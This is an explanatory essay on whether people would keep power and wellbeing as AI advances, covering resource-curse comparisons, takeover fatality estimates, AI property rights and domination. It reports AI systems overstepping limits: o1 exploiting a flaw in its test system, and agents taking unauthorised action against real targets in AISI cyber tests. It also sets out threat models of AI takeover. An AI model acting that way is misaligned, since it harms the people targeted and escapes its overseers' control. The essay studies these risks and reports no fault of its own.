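Drago and Laine also suggest that the curse would have begun if a country came to rely on taxes from AI companies about as much as Norway or Saudi Arabia relies on oil. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. By comparison, the average OECD government got 11.5% of its revenue from taxes on companies in 2022. This measure is useful because anyone can check it, but a high figure would show only that the government's incentive had changed, not that the government had started to neglect people.

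They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, which need workers. AI would keep improving, and it could replace soldiers and officials as well as oil workers.

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about elites. Once they no longer depended on workers, they would have no incentive to support a basic income and some incentive to undo reforms such as public education. He considers this possibility unlikely but catastrophic. He also argues that governments have served people partly out of fear, since industrial countries built pensions, unemployment insurance and public health care to head off socialist revolutions. A government with reliable robot soldiers would have less reason to fear a revolution.

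A third reason is that people can vote, and AI doesn't directly take that away. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article about legal responsibility for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Duvenaud doubts that this would be enough. He expects people who live on government payments to spend much of their time campaigning for bigger ones. Governments might find so many full-time activists intolerable and restrict protest, which they could do because they would no longer need people to move around freely and go to work. He thinks competition between countries would push even well-meaning governments this way. The interviewer wasn't convinced that the competition would be fierce enough, and Duvenaud conceded that leaders might see the danger and cooperate to avoid it.

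### Would people keep what they own?

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, gives the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages may disappear, but argues that if AI systems own nothing, all income would go to the people who own capital, though there might be very few of them. Even if AI systems could earn wages, companies could quickly build more computers to run more of them, and competition would push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI systems' income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

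Kulveit answered in the comments below Davidson's post that it is difficult to own a share of everything when the economy is changing rapidly. Property and taxation also depend on a state to enforce them, so both replies assume that the state still works for people. Finally, someone can receive income in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent.

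Duvenaud compares future owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections, and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as he knows, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. He notes that in 2025 ordinary investors had no direct way to buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, although bigger investors did. He says nobody set out to exclude the public, but most people were missing one of the largest creations of wealth in history.

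Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on it completely. Duvenaud's interview suggests an answer. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and loses $100,000 in savings has lost two years' pay and can start again, but someone who loses the same savings and has no way to earn a wage has lost everything. This shows that losing property would do more harm, but not that it would become more likely. Some of the most powerful people in the country would own a lot of property and would want the law to protect it, though it is less certain that the law would also protect someone with a small pension.

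Kings are a weaker example of gradual disempowerment than aristocrats. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II was overthrown and replaced by a king who accepted much less power. Later kings gave up the rest partly because they knew what had happened to those two. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is an ordinary AI takeover. Aristocrats lost power more gradually, but they kept their houses and much of their influence for generations. Their disempowerment was relative, since they had a smaller share of a richer country, and they came nowhere near starving.

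### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

Davidson's other main argument is that people with well-aligned AI would see the problem coming. A truthful AI adviser could tell a voter that a new law would weaken her rights, or tell a president that an arms race would end with machines in charge. Because the process is gradual, people would have years to respond, and better AI to help them. If everyone stood to lose, they would all have a strong incentive to stop the process. Davidson adds that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and their leaders deal with one another repeatedly, which makes it easier to punish cheating and keep agreements.

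Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope. But he thinks people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as Europeans did before the First World War. Preventing one by agreement also requires someone who can make the agreement and keep it. He imagines monkeys living in a forest beside a growing city. A single government could declare the forest a reserve. Without such a government, each new neighbour has a reason to take a little more land, even if most people in the city are fond of monkeys.

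He also doubts that governments would let people have advisers fully on their side. AI companies already stop their systems from helping with bombs, and nearly everyone approves. But a government might also want to stop AI from helping its opponents organise an effective protest. It could keep unrestricted systems for itself and allow the public only limited ones. It could easily justify such rules on grounds of safety, so this seems a more serious problem for Davidson than the difficulty of reaching agreements.

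The two sides also mean different things by alignment. Kulveit asked whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it served the institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice and change the system's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. Neither has a full answer, since government departments sometimes protect themselves at the public's expense and ministers sometimes reform them.

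Davidson then tried to make the strongest case for the other side. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies selling systems that flatter their users and play down distant risks, because customers prefer them. People who hand more decisions to AI get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify it. Some still want the truth, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth and nobody else listens. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. One reason is that slightly misaligned AI might not stay that way. Millions of copies could work on alignment, and they would either largely solve the problem or prove so badly misaligned that an ordinary takeover was the greater danger. This reasoning fails if companies know how to build truthful AI and choose not to sell it.

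### Would everyone lose power, or everyone except a few?

Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were aligned. He guesses that all humans losing power despite alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He agrees that citizens whose work has no value could lose influence to a small group of owners, executives and officials, even without a coup.

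Duvenaud thinks it matters less who the rulers are than whether they need the people they rule. He would be less scared of a machine government that depended on people than of a human dictator who did not. He expects gradual disempowerment to get partway before something faster, such as a coup, takes over, because a public with weak ties to the army and the state would struggle to resist. According to a summary of the interview by Wilbin, he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70% to 80%. This is a personal estimate that covers much more than extinction, and most others in this debate would put it lower.

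In both forecasts, ordinary citizens lose the bargaining power that comes from work, and how they are treated depends on laws, elections and the goodwill of whoever holds power.

### What happened in countries that live on oil

Four countries show how differently governments can treat people when much of their revenue comes from oil. The figures below are rounded and date from the mid-2020s. Incomes are adjusted for local prices. The last column gives each country's score for political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American research organisation, to the nearest five points.

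| Country | Yearly income per person | Life expectancy | Freedom score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | Over $100,000 | 83 | 100 |
| Oman | About $40,000 | 80 | 25 |
| Saudi Arabia | At least $50,000 | 79 | 10 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Under $20,000 | 64 | 5 |

Omanis and Saudis live only three or four years less than Norwegians, even though they can't vote their rulers out. So a government can keep people healthy for decades without giving them much say. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, uses the resource curse to argue that governments must act before they lose the incentive to care about citizens. But it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Oman and Saudi Arabia.

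The most informative comparison is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The Intelligence Curse takes it from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, a drop of 94%. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, a drop of 59%, and stayed above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, whose large oil income began only in the mid-1990s. But 15 years of that income should have bought more than it did; most of the money went to a small circle around the president.

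Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear losing power. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion in the south and rapidly expanded public services. On this account, Omanis got clinics because they could threaten his rule, not because he needed their taxes.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone from an autocrat with advanced AI. Surveillance could detect a revolt early, drones could defeat it, and a ruler who had bought peace with welfare could return to repression. However, the Omani case gives some reason for hope. The rebellion was over by the mid-1970s, but child deaths kept falling for decades. Once people expect clinics and schools, a ruler may find it easier to keep paying for them than to take them away, especially if he is rich.

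Norway had a different protection, because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a free press when it found oil. It put the oil money into a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or over $300,000 per person. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries which were already quite democratic did not. If AI works like oil, a country would do best to build strong institutions before the money arrives. Norway is a weak test of the main argument, though, because about 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so the government still needs Norwegians to work.

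The Gulf monarchies complicate the idea that being needed protects people. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work there, but they can't vote, rarely become citizens, and may have to leave if they lose their jobs. The economy needs them more than it needs many citizens, yet citizens get the secure public jobs and generous benefits. Workers who are easy to replace have little bargaining power, however essential their work is. Citizens do well because rulers want to keep them content. But Duvenaud notes that even members of the extended Saudi royal family, who may hold comfortable jobs with little to do, can lose those jobs if they cause political trouble.

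These cases disprove the claim that a government with its own source of money always neglects its people, but they can't show what would happen if a government needed nobody. Every one of these countries has relied on human soldiers, officials, doctors and engineers, even if many came from abroad. The president of Equatorial Guinea has to keep his guards loyal, and the oil states sell to foreign customers whose economies run on human work. Full automation would end all of these dependencies at once, and no country has been in that position.

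### Do people live longer when they can vote?

If elections improve people's health even when the economy doesn't change, votes may have some influence on governments that doesn't depend on the economy. Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019), in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, studied 170 countries. One part of the study covered 15 countries that clearly became democratic between 1980 and 2000 and stayed that way. They compared each with an average of 55 countries that had remained autocracies, weighted to match the new democracy on income, schooling, child mortality and the share of people living in cities.

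Ten years after becoming democracies, the new democracies had a life expectancy at age 15 that was 3% higher than in the comparison group. For someone who could otherwise expect another 55 years, that is about 20 more months of life. The figures leave out the effect of HIV because foreign donors had paid for HIV treatment in both democracies and autocracies.

The researchers measured each country's "democratic experience", the sum of its democracy scores since 1900, with older years weighted slightly less. It explained about 22% of the variation over time in a country's death rate from heart and circulatory disease, more than national income did. Countries that gained democratic experience also tended to raise government health spending, but did not tend to get richer. When the researchers removed free and fair elections from the measure, the link with deaths from injuries and non-infectious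 diseases disappeared. This suggests that leaders improve hospitals because voters can remove them from office.

The study can't prove that democracy caused the improvement. A country that becomes democratic may change in other ways at the same time, and matching countries on income and schooling won't account for all of these changes. *Democracy Matters for Child Health* reports that most earlier studies link democracy to better health, while a few find little or no effect. Bollyky and colleagues count at least four that found no clear link between democracy and infant and child deaths.

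The best-known sceptical study is *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006) by the political scientist Michael Ross. He argued that earlier comparisons made democracies look better than they were by leaving out many autocracies with good health records. After correcting for this and other problems, he found that democracy had little or no effect on deaths of infants and young children. Democracies did spend more on health and education, but the benefits seemed to go mainly to middle- and high-income people.

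Both findings can be true. Ross looked at child deaths, which are concentrated among the poor and which foreign donors have worked hard to reduce everywhere. Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda all added ten years or more to life expectancy between 1996 and 2016 under largely undemocratic governments, with a lot of foreign aid. Bollyky and colleagues looked at adults and found the clearest benefits of democracy for illnesses such as heart disease, which require lasting investment in hospitals and which donors have mostly ignored. Middle-class voters also get heart disease, so politicians have reason to respond. Neither result shows that elections would make a government look after a poor minority.

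All the democracies in these studies also needed their citizens to work, so the studies can't separate the power of the vote from the power of labour. Pensioners are the closest to a test case. They vote but do little paid work, and rich democracies spend more on pensions than on almost anything else. This doesn't prove that votes alone are enough, because workers pay for those pensions and hope to receive one themselves. If AI did most of the work, people without jobs would be a majority of voters, which should make them harder to ignore. They would still depend on honest elections, and on a government strong enough to tax the companies that owned the AI.

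## If AI systems held power, would they keep people alive and well?

If people had already lost control to AI systems, suddenly or gradually, they would live on whatever those systems allowed them. They couldn't vote the AI out, and a strike would achieve nothing. Some researchers still expect many or most people to survive, because sparing them would take very few of the AI's resources. Others reply that this won't help if no AI system wants to spare them. One writer estimates that a takeover would kill about 50% of people on average, and another estimates about 89%.

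### What sparing people would cost

An advanced AI civilisation might surround the Sun with solar collectors to capture all its energy. It could leave a gap so that Earth still got daylight. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere whose radius is our distance from the Sun, and Earth blocks only a small disc of that sphere. Earth's share of the light is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

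where R is Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres, and d is the distance to the Sun, about 150 billion metres. The result is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the same fraction, although he thinks the AI would close the gap. He adds that people could live on much less. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. They would actually need more than that, because growing food wastes most of the energy that goes into it.

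An AI that kept people alive might lose more from slower growth than from leaving Earth its sunlight. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects AI-run industry to grow until it makes Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. He thinks sparing people would delay the AI's expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year.

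Even a short delay would leave the AI systems with slightly less, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are reachable and that one is lost every few years. At one every three years, a month's delay would lose about one part in 140 billion. Greenblatt's estimate of the loss is looser, at well under a billionth of everything the AI systems would eventually have. He thinks preserving Earth's environment would probably also take less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth.

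### Comfortable but powerless

Nesov thinks the most likely outcome is "permanent disempowerment", in which AI systems take nearly all the reachable universe and humanity survives but never gets more than a sliver of it. He offers rough personal guesses for what happens if AI development continues on its present course and soon leads to AGI. He gives about a 20% chance to human extinction, 2% to a future in which humanity gets a significant part of the universe, and perhaps 1% to one that warps human life against people's wishes. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment.

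Nesov expects life on the sliver left to people to be good. Farm animals suffer because people profit from their bodies, and treating them badly makes the meat cheaper. Superintelligent AI would have no work for people, so it would gain nothing by exploiting them. People lose their bargaining power with a government when nobody needs them, but in Nesov's scenario that also removes the motive to mistreat them. Once the AI had decided to keep people alive, giving them good medicine and housing would take few extra resources.

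People still couldn't grow into minds as powerful as the AI systems in charge, because that would take more matter and energy than they had. After the stars had burned out, having only a small share of resources would also shorten their lives.

All of this assumes that AI systems care about people at least slightly. Nesov's comparison is that people probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took few resources and was completely safe.

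### Would AI systems have a reason to pay?

Yudkowsky thinks that arguments based on how few resources AI systems would need to keep people alive leave out the motive. The billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and one part in 2.2 billion of that is $77. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but he doesn't. In Yudkowsky's view, whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, which is far fewer than the number of things he could spend it on.

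People probably couldn't buy the sunlight either, because comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that anyone can earn a living. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but the work of many was no longer worth the cost of feeding them, and some were sent to glue factories. A superintelligence would let people keep their sunlight in return for work only if they could use it to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could.

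An indifferent AI might even gain by killing people. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival, and that killing them might be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied that an AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using far less than a trillionth of its resources. This answers Soares only if the AI is already secure and no longer fighting for control.

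Everyone in this exchange agrees that people would die if the AI didn't care about them at all and nobody else gave it a reason to spare them. They disagree about how likely that is. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the comments on Soares's post that an AI would only have to care about people very slightly to save them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on endangered species, or out of respect for gods they don't believe in. He expects training to produce messy preferences, so an AI that people had created and dealt with might well care about them a little. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

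Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems would have at least slight concern for people, or some outside incentive with the same effect, at about 85%. He thinks that would be enough to spare people about four times in five, for an overall chance of roughly 70%. One reader found his reasoning sensible but couldn't put the first number above 10% to 15%. That change alone would cut the 70% to about 10%.

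An AI might also have outside incentives to treat people well. If it expected to meet aliens, it might keep people alive in case some of the aliens would give it something in return. It might also be kind to people if it suspected that it was in a simulation, built by someone who wanted to see how it treated a defeated species and would reward kindness. Nobody knows whether such aliens or simulations exist, or whether an AI would act on the possibility, so these incentives don't justify much confidence that it would keep people alive and well.

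### What today's models can add

Today's language models learn from human writing, and companies then train them to be helpful. Nesov thinks this might be enough to give their successors a slight regard for people. The regard today's models show is some evidence against the idea that an AI's goals would be completely unrelated to ours, but they have shown it only while people could correct them or switch them off. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an unambitious friend, whose modest life is little evidence of what he would do with the universe, since nobody has ever offered it to him.

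Yudkowsky also uses an incident from 2024 as evidence that capable AI will be ambitious. In a security test, OpenAI's model o1 was asked to break into software, but the software had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the software itself, and made it output the answer. Yudkowsky thinks training AI to solve harder problems will keep making it more persistent, and that companies will replace any system that doesn't try hard. The incident shows persistence, but o1 was trying to solve a puzzle, and its behaviour is little evidence of whether it would have stopped to avoid hurting someone.

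AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during cyber tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. This is weak evidence of how AI systems would treat people if they held power, because completing a task is very different from ruling over people, and because AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real. Anthropic reviewed several such incidents and found that its models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and were sometimes willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. That willingness resembles the danger that Greenblatt describes, in which people die as a by-product of something else. Companies may be able to train it out, though,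 and nobody knows whether it would persist in a much more capable system.

### Weak concern could take the wrong form

An AI might care about something similar to people without caring about the people alive now. Soares compares such an AI to a nature lover with unlimited power, who might preserve the wilderness but stop the animals from suffering and change the scenery to taste. An AI that preserved humanity in this way might end up with only an imitation of it. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85% estimate imagined crude simulated humans who praised the AI all day.

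Some of the ways to keep humanity going that take the fewest resources would be terrible for the people involved. The AI could destroy the environment and keep people in shelters. It could scan everyone's brain, with or without permission, and discard the bodies. Nesov mentions a method that would take even fewer resources, in which the AI lets everyone alive today die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

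Keeping people would take few resources, which makes it easier for an AI to do but doesn't determine what the AI would preserve. People who remained in control could complain about a bad arrangement and change it. If an AI held power, they would depend on it having understood what they wanted and continuing to care.

Competition could also eliminate AI systems' weak concern for people. If many AI systems were building successors and competing for resources, those that spent nothing on people would have a slight advantage, and after many generations they might hold most of the power. The AI systems could prevent this by agreeing early on to protect people, if enough of them wanted to.

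### How many people might die?

Greenblatt distinguishes three ways a takeover could kill people. His estimates apply only if misaligned AI systems seize nearly all power, and they don't cover AI systems that gain power through trade and keep their side of the deal.

| Cause of death | Chance that everyone dies | Wider toll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry makes Earth uninhabitable | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
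| AI wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| Violence during the takeover, including failed attempts | 5%, if industry has not already killed everyone | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

He puts the total chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so his overall expected death toll is roughly half of everyone alive. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains without consent and turns them into very different people, but not if they agree to live on as software.

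An AI's slight concern for people would do most to prevent deaths from industry, but it could fail even there. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed too long. Or it might never get round to saving people, just as human organisations often neglect small, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work.

Rivalry seems the most serious of these problems. When several AI systems compete, they lose almost nothing as a group from a few days' delay, but one of them could lose its whole share. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

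If an AI cared only slightly about people, that would do little to prevent violence during the takeover itself. Killing people might make the difference between winning and losing, so the AI would have to care about them a great deal to hold back. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI would be more dangerous here, because it would find it harder to win without killing people. But it might also need human allies for a while and spare lives to keep them.

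John Clark Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt, expects that either few people would die or nearly everyone would. He argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and would either stop the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies can hold off a disaster for a while, but deaths rise very quickly once they fail. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its options rationally, since today's models often misbehave when their reasoning has gone badly wrong.

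Across all the ways superintelligence might turn out, Levin estimates a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, and an 8% chance of anything in between. His figures imply that, if there is a takeover, about 89% of people would die on average.

His argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill billions by accident and then leave the survivors alone. It is less convincing about the takeover itself, because an AI that released a disease to win a war might have no reason to hunt down the survivors once it had won. Disasters can stop partway, as the Black Death did after killing something like a third to a half of Europe's people, although nobody was directing it.

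The difference matters for Bostrom's calculations, in which the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. A launch with a 30% chance of takeover would count as a 15% risk on Greenblatt's average and a 27% risk on Levin's. But this assumes that survivors would live as long as they would after a successful launch. An AI that cared just enough not to kill people might leave them room to live but give them no new medicine.

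### Could property rights protect people?

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* proposes a way to protect people even if AI systems don't care about them. Assadi would let AI systems with stable goals earn wages, sign contracts, and own property such as land and shares. They would then depend on the same property laws as people do. If some AI systems robbed people, others would wonder whether they would be robbed next, and might stop working and investing.

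Assadi compares people's position to that of Alaska, whose non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it all, and would easily win a war over it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would seem safe afterward. He also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized land and factories, industrial output fell by 80%, and the grain harvest fell by 40%. The seizures did great damage, but Russia's civil war also caused part of the collapse.

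Salib and Goldstein had already proposed a similar law in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law, the best strategy for both people and AI systems is to disable or destroy the other side, even though both would lose heavily from a conflict. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could begin with small trades and have something to lose by fighting. This approach works best while AI systems still want something people produce. Assadi wants his version to work even when people produce nothing and live entirely on their investments.

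In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan objected that AI systems could agree to rob only those who do no useful work. That rule would be clear and would leave productive systems safe. Assadi replied that most AI systems will eventually be obsolete too, so a system that expects newer models to overtake it and wants to keep its savings has reason to oppose the rule. But a system that could keep upgrading itself would have much less to fear from the rule.

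Filan also worried that one theft could lead to more, since property is harder to protect once someone has got away with taking it. If each of 200 AI systems independently has a 0.5% chance of trying to take people's property, the chance that at least one tries is 63%. Assadi thinks the others might police the offender to protect the system of property rights as a whole. But if AI systems came to control the government, they could take land legally by taxing it so heavily that people had to sell it. By Assadi's argument, they might hold back for fear that a later generation would do the same to them.

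The history he discusses offers mixed support. Many conquerors left local rulers with some of their land, and the Mongols found it more profitable to tax China than to depopulate it. But the United States forced the Cherokees off their land even though it had made treaties with them and they had adopted modern farming. Assadi considers this irrational, because it made other tribes less willing to trust American promises. AI systems might also act against their own interests.

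Companies would also have less reason to build AI systems they had to pay. Assadi suggests companies could keep a share of the wages, or train systems that chose to hand the money over. Filan replies that a company able to train such systems could train its AI to do whatever the company wanted, so people wouldn't need the protection of property law. Assadi expects the first systems to be easy to align and later generations to drift out of alignment, and sees property law as a safeguard for that later period.

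He accepts that the plan would fail against a single AI that quickly became stronger than everyone else combined, since it would need no trading partners. It could also fail if AI systems coordinated so well that they didn't need property law. He puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% with AI property rights, and perhaps twice that without them. Many of the researchers he disagrees with would put both figures higher. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies.

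Assadi also expects AI systems to own most of the world's property eventually, because they would earn more than people and invest their earnings. That would disempower people relative to AI systems. Property rights protect only those who own something, so everyone else would still need someone to tax the AI systems' income and share the revenue with them.

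## Does it matter who decides if people live long and well?

Suppose the hopeful forecasts come true, and AI systems or a few people who command them hold power and keep everyone healthy and comfortable for centuries. People could still want a say. It helps them correct mistakes and protect what they have, which becomes more important as lives get longer. Making choices that matter may also be part of a good life in itself. This second reason rests more on philosophical argument than on experiments, and the best-known experiment provides weaker evidence than its reputation suggests.

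### A say as protection

Rulers can do terrible harm through ignorance. Famine killed roughly 30 million people in China between 1958 and 1961. Local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and no newspaper could contradict them. According to the economist Amartya Sen, the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. Sen argues that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because reporters expose the shortage and voters punish the government. Elections protect people less well against slower harms. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that democratic India had a much higher ordinary death rate than China, and that the extra deaths exceeded the famine's toll every eight years.

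A superintelligent ruler could track the food supply without relying on newspapers. But it could still misjudge what people want, and nothing would force it to keep caring about them.

Long lives make a loss of goodwill much more dangerous. Suppose people must take a treatment every year to stay young, much as people with HIV must keep taking their drugs, and the supplier can stop providing it. With Bostrom's death rates, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the supplier also had a 1% chance each year of cutting them off for good, they would spend an average of only about 93 years on the treatment, or about 580 years if the chance were 0.1%. An arrangement with a 95% chance of lasting 50 years has only about a 36% chance of lasting 1,000.

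Voting would give people a way to resist being cut off, which foreign patients lacked when the United States paused its HIV funding. It wouldn't remove the danger, since a majority can cut people off too.

### Wellbeing and agency

In his 1984 lectures, Sen distinguished a person's wellbeing from her agency. Wellbeing is how well her own life goes. Agency is her ability to pursue whatever she values, including things that do nothing for her comfort.

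Imagine a healthy woman of 150 whose medicine, home and food all come from an AI system that rules her country. She wants the river near her town to run wild again. If the system dams it, she stays healthy but loses something she cares about, and she could do nothing to prevent it. If the system happens to restore the river, she gets what she wanted but had no part in it. In later work, Sen separated these two kinds of success, having one's aims come about and helping to bring them about. A kind ruler can provide only the first for her.

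Sen didn't think people must always control things themselves. When a government wipes out malaria, people are freer to live as they wish, even though they didn't do the work themselves. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines a disabled person in three situations. In the first, nobody helps her and she can't leave the house. In the second, volunteers or a public service always take her wherever she wants to go. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. The second and third are equally good if only her ability to go out matters, but the third may be better if it also matters whether her helpers could refuse. Sen thought both comparisons were informative, and that no single measure of freedom could replace them.

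The 150-year-old woman is like someone who relies on volunteers. She is much better off than a person without help, so her comfort has value. But she has no claim on her helper if it stops helping.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks such dependence is itself a loss of freedom. In his best-known example, a slave has a kindly master who never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to another person's power to interfere at will, even if the other person never uses it.

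Pettit accepts some interference. A government that collects taxes interferes with people, but it doesn't dominate them if they can effectively challenge its decisions. He also suggests an "eyeball test", under which free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are rich and others poor.

Sparrow (2023) applies this to superintelligence in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. A superintelligence might consult people before every decision and do what they asked, but if it stopped listening, they probably couldn't overthrow it as citizens can ultimately overthrow a government. Sparrow concludes that people would be like pets, and that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". They might try to please the system in case it turned against them, and find it hard to make long-term plans. Even a guarantee that the system would never want to harm people might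 not be enough for Sparrow. It would have to be unable to harm them, and he doubts anyone could build such a limit into it.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since a perfectly good God could also interfere at will. He imagines that people become so decadent and fearful that they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. A friendly AI that could stop them would be better than one that always obeyed. Luck thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone still prevents great wrongs. He compares this to parents, who have to dominate their children to some extent in order to care for them.

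Luck shows that domination can be worth accepting, as with parents' power over their children. But that power is acceptable because courts can remove a child from a cruel home and because it ends when the child grows up. A superintelligence might answer to nobody, and its power might never end. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

Domination also comes in degrees. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power. But someone who dislikes one chatbot can usually switch to another, so they are less dominated than the 150-year-old woman, who can't change rulers.

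One way to weigh domination against longer life is to treat domination as a reduction in quality of life. Suppose people thought a year under a kindly master was worth 70% of an ordinary year. If the launch gave them 1,400 years instead of the 40 they would otherwise have, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in Bostrom's simple formula would fall only from 97% to 96%. If it gave them 60 years, the limit would fall from 33% to about 5%. So a modest dislike of being ruled could outweigh a modest gain in lifespan, but not an enormous gain. People who regard freedom as a right would reject this calculation.

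### Do most people have any influence to lose?

Some people doubt that most of humanity would notice if AI made the big decisions instead of other people. An ordinary worker doesn't set her own wages, decide which technologies companies develop, or prevent recessions. Her vote almost never decides an election, and software she doesn't understand selects much of what she watches. Most people are fairly happy anyway, because they care more about their families, friends and hobbies than about steering civilisation. If strangers already run the world, it may not matter much to most people whether machines replace them.

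Individuals usually have little power over these decisions, but people can have power when they act together. In an election with ten million voters and two candidates, one voter has almost no chance of deciding the result, but any five million and one of them can replace the government. The Treatment Action Campaign won a court case that made South Africa supply HIV drugs, which no single member could have done alone. If AI systems held all power, people couldn't change the outcome even if they all agreed.

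People also benefit from collective power that they never use themselves. A woman who has never attended a protest may still have a good clinic because politicians worry about voters like her. If voters lost their power, she would lose that protection, even if her daily life felt the same at first.

The argument is stronger for people who have little collective power now. Someone in Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle has kept most of the oil money, might reasonably prefer to be ruled by a competent and kind machine. But a machine might be harder to remove than human rulers, who grow old and need loyal guards.

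A reader's comment on a newsletter from Forethought, which publishes research on the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes agency over one's own life from human control over the largest questions. A person might choose her work, friends and home while a machine decided whether humanity spread to other planets. Many people might accept that if they were sure of keeping their personal choices, but whoever decides the large questions can also decide how many personal choices are left.

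### Could handing over decisions give people more control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people might get more of what they want by letting aligned AI decide. He says people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could do better in all three respects. He thinks refusing to hand over control to such systems could be a grave mistake, and compares human decision-makers to a ten-year-old in charge of big decisions.

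Sen's malaria example supports part of this. People who want a disease gone have more effective freedom if a competent agency eliminates it than if they each try and fail. An AI system that ran hospitals well might free millions of people to do other things. Requiring a tired official to make every decision wouldn't make patients freer.

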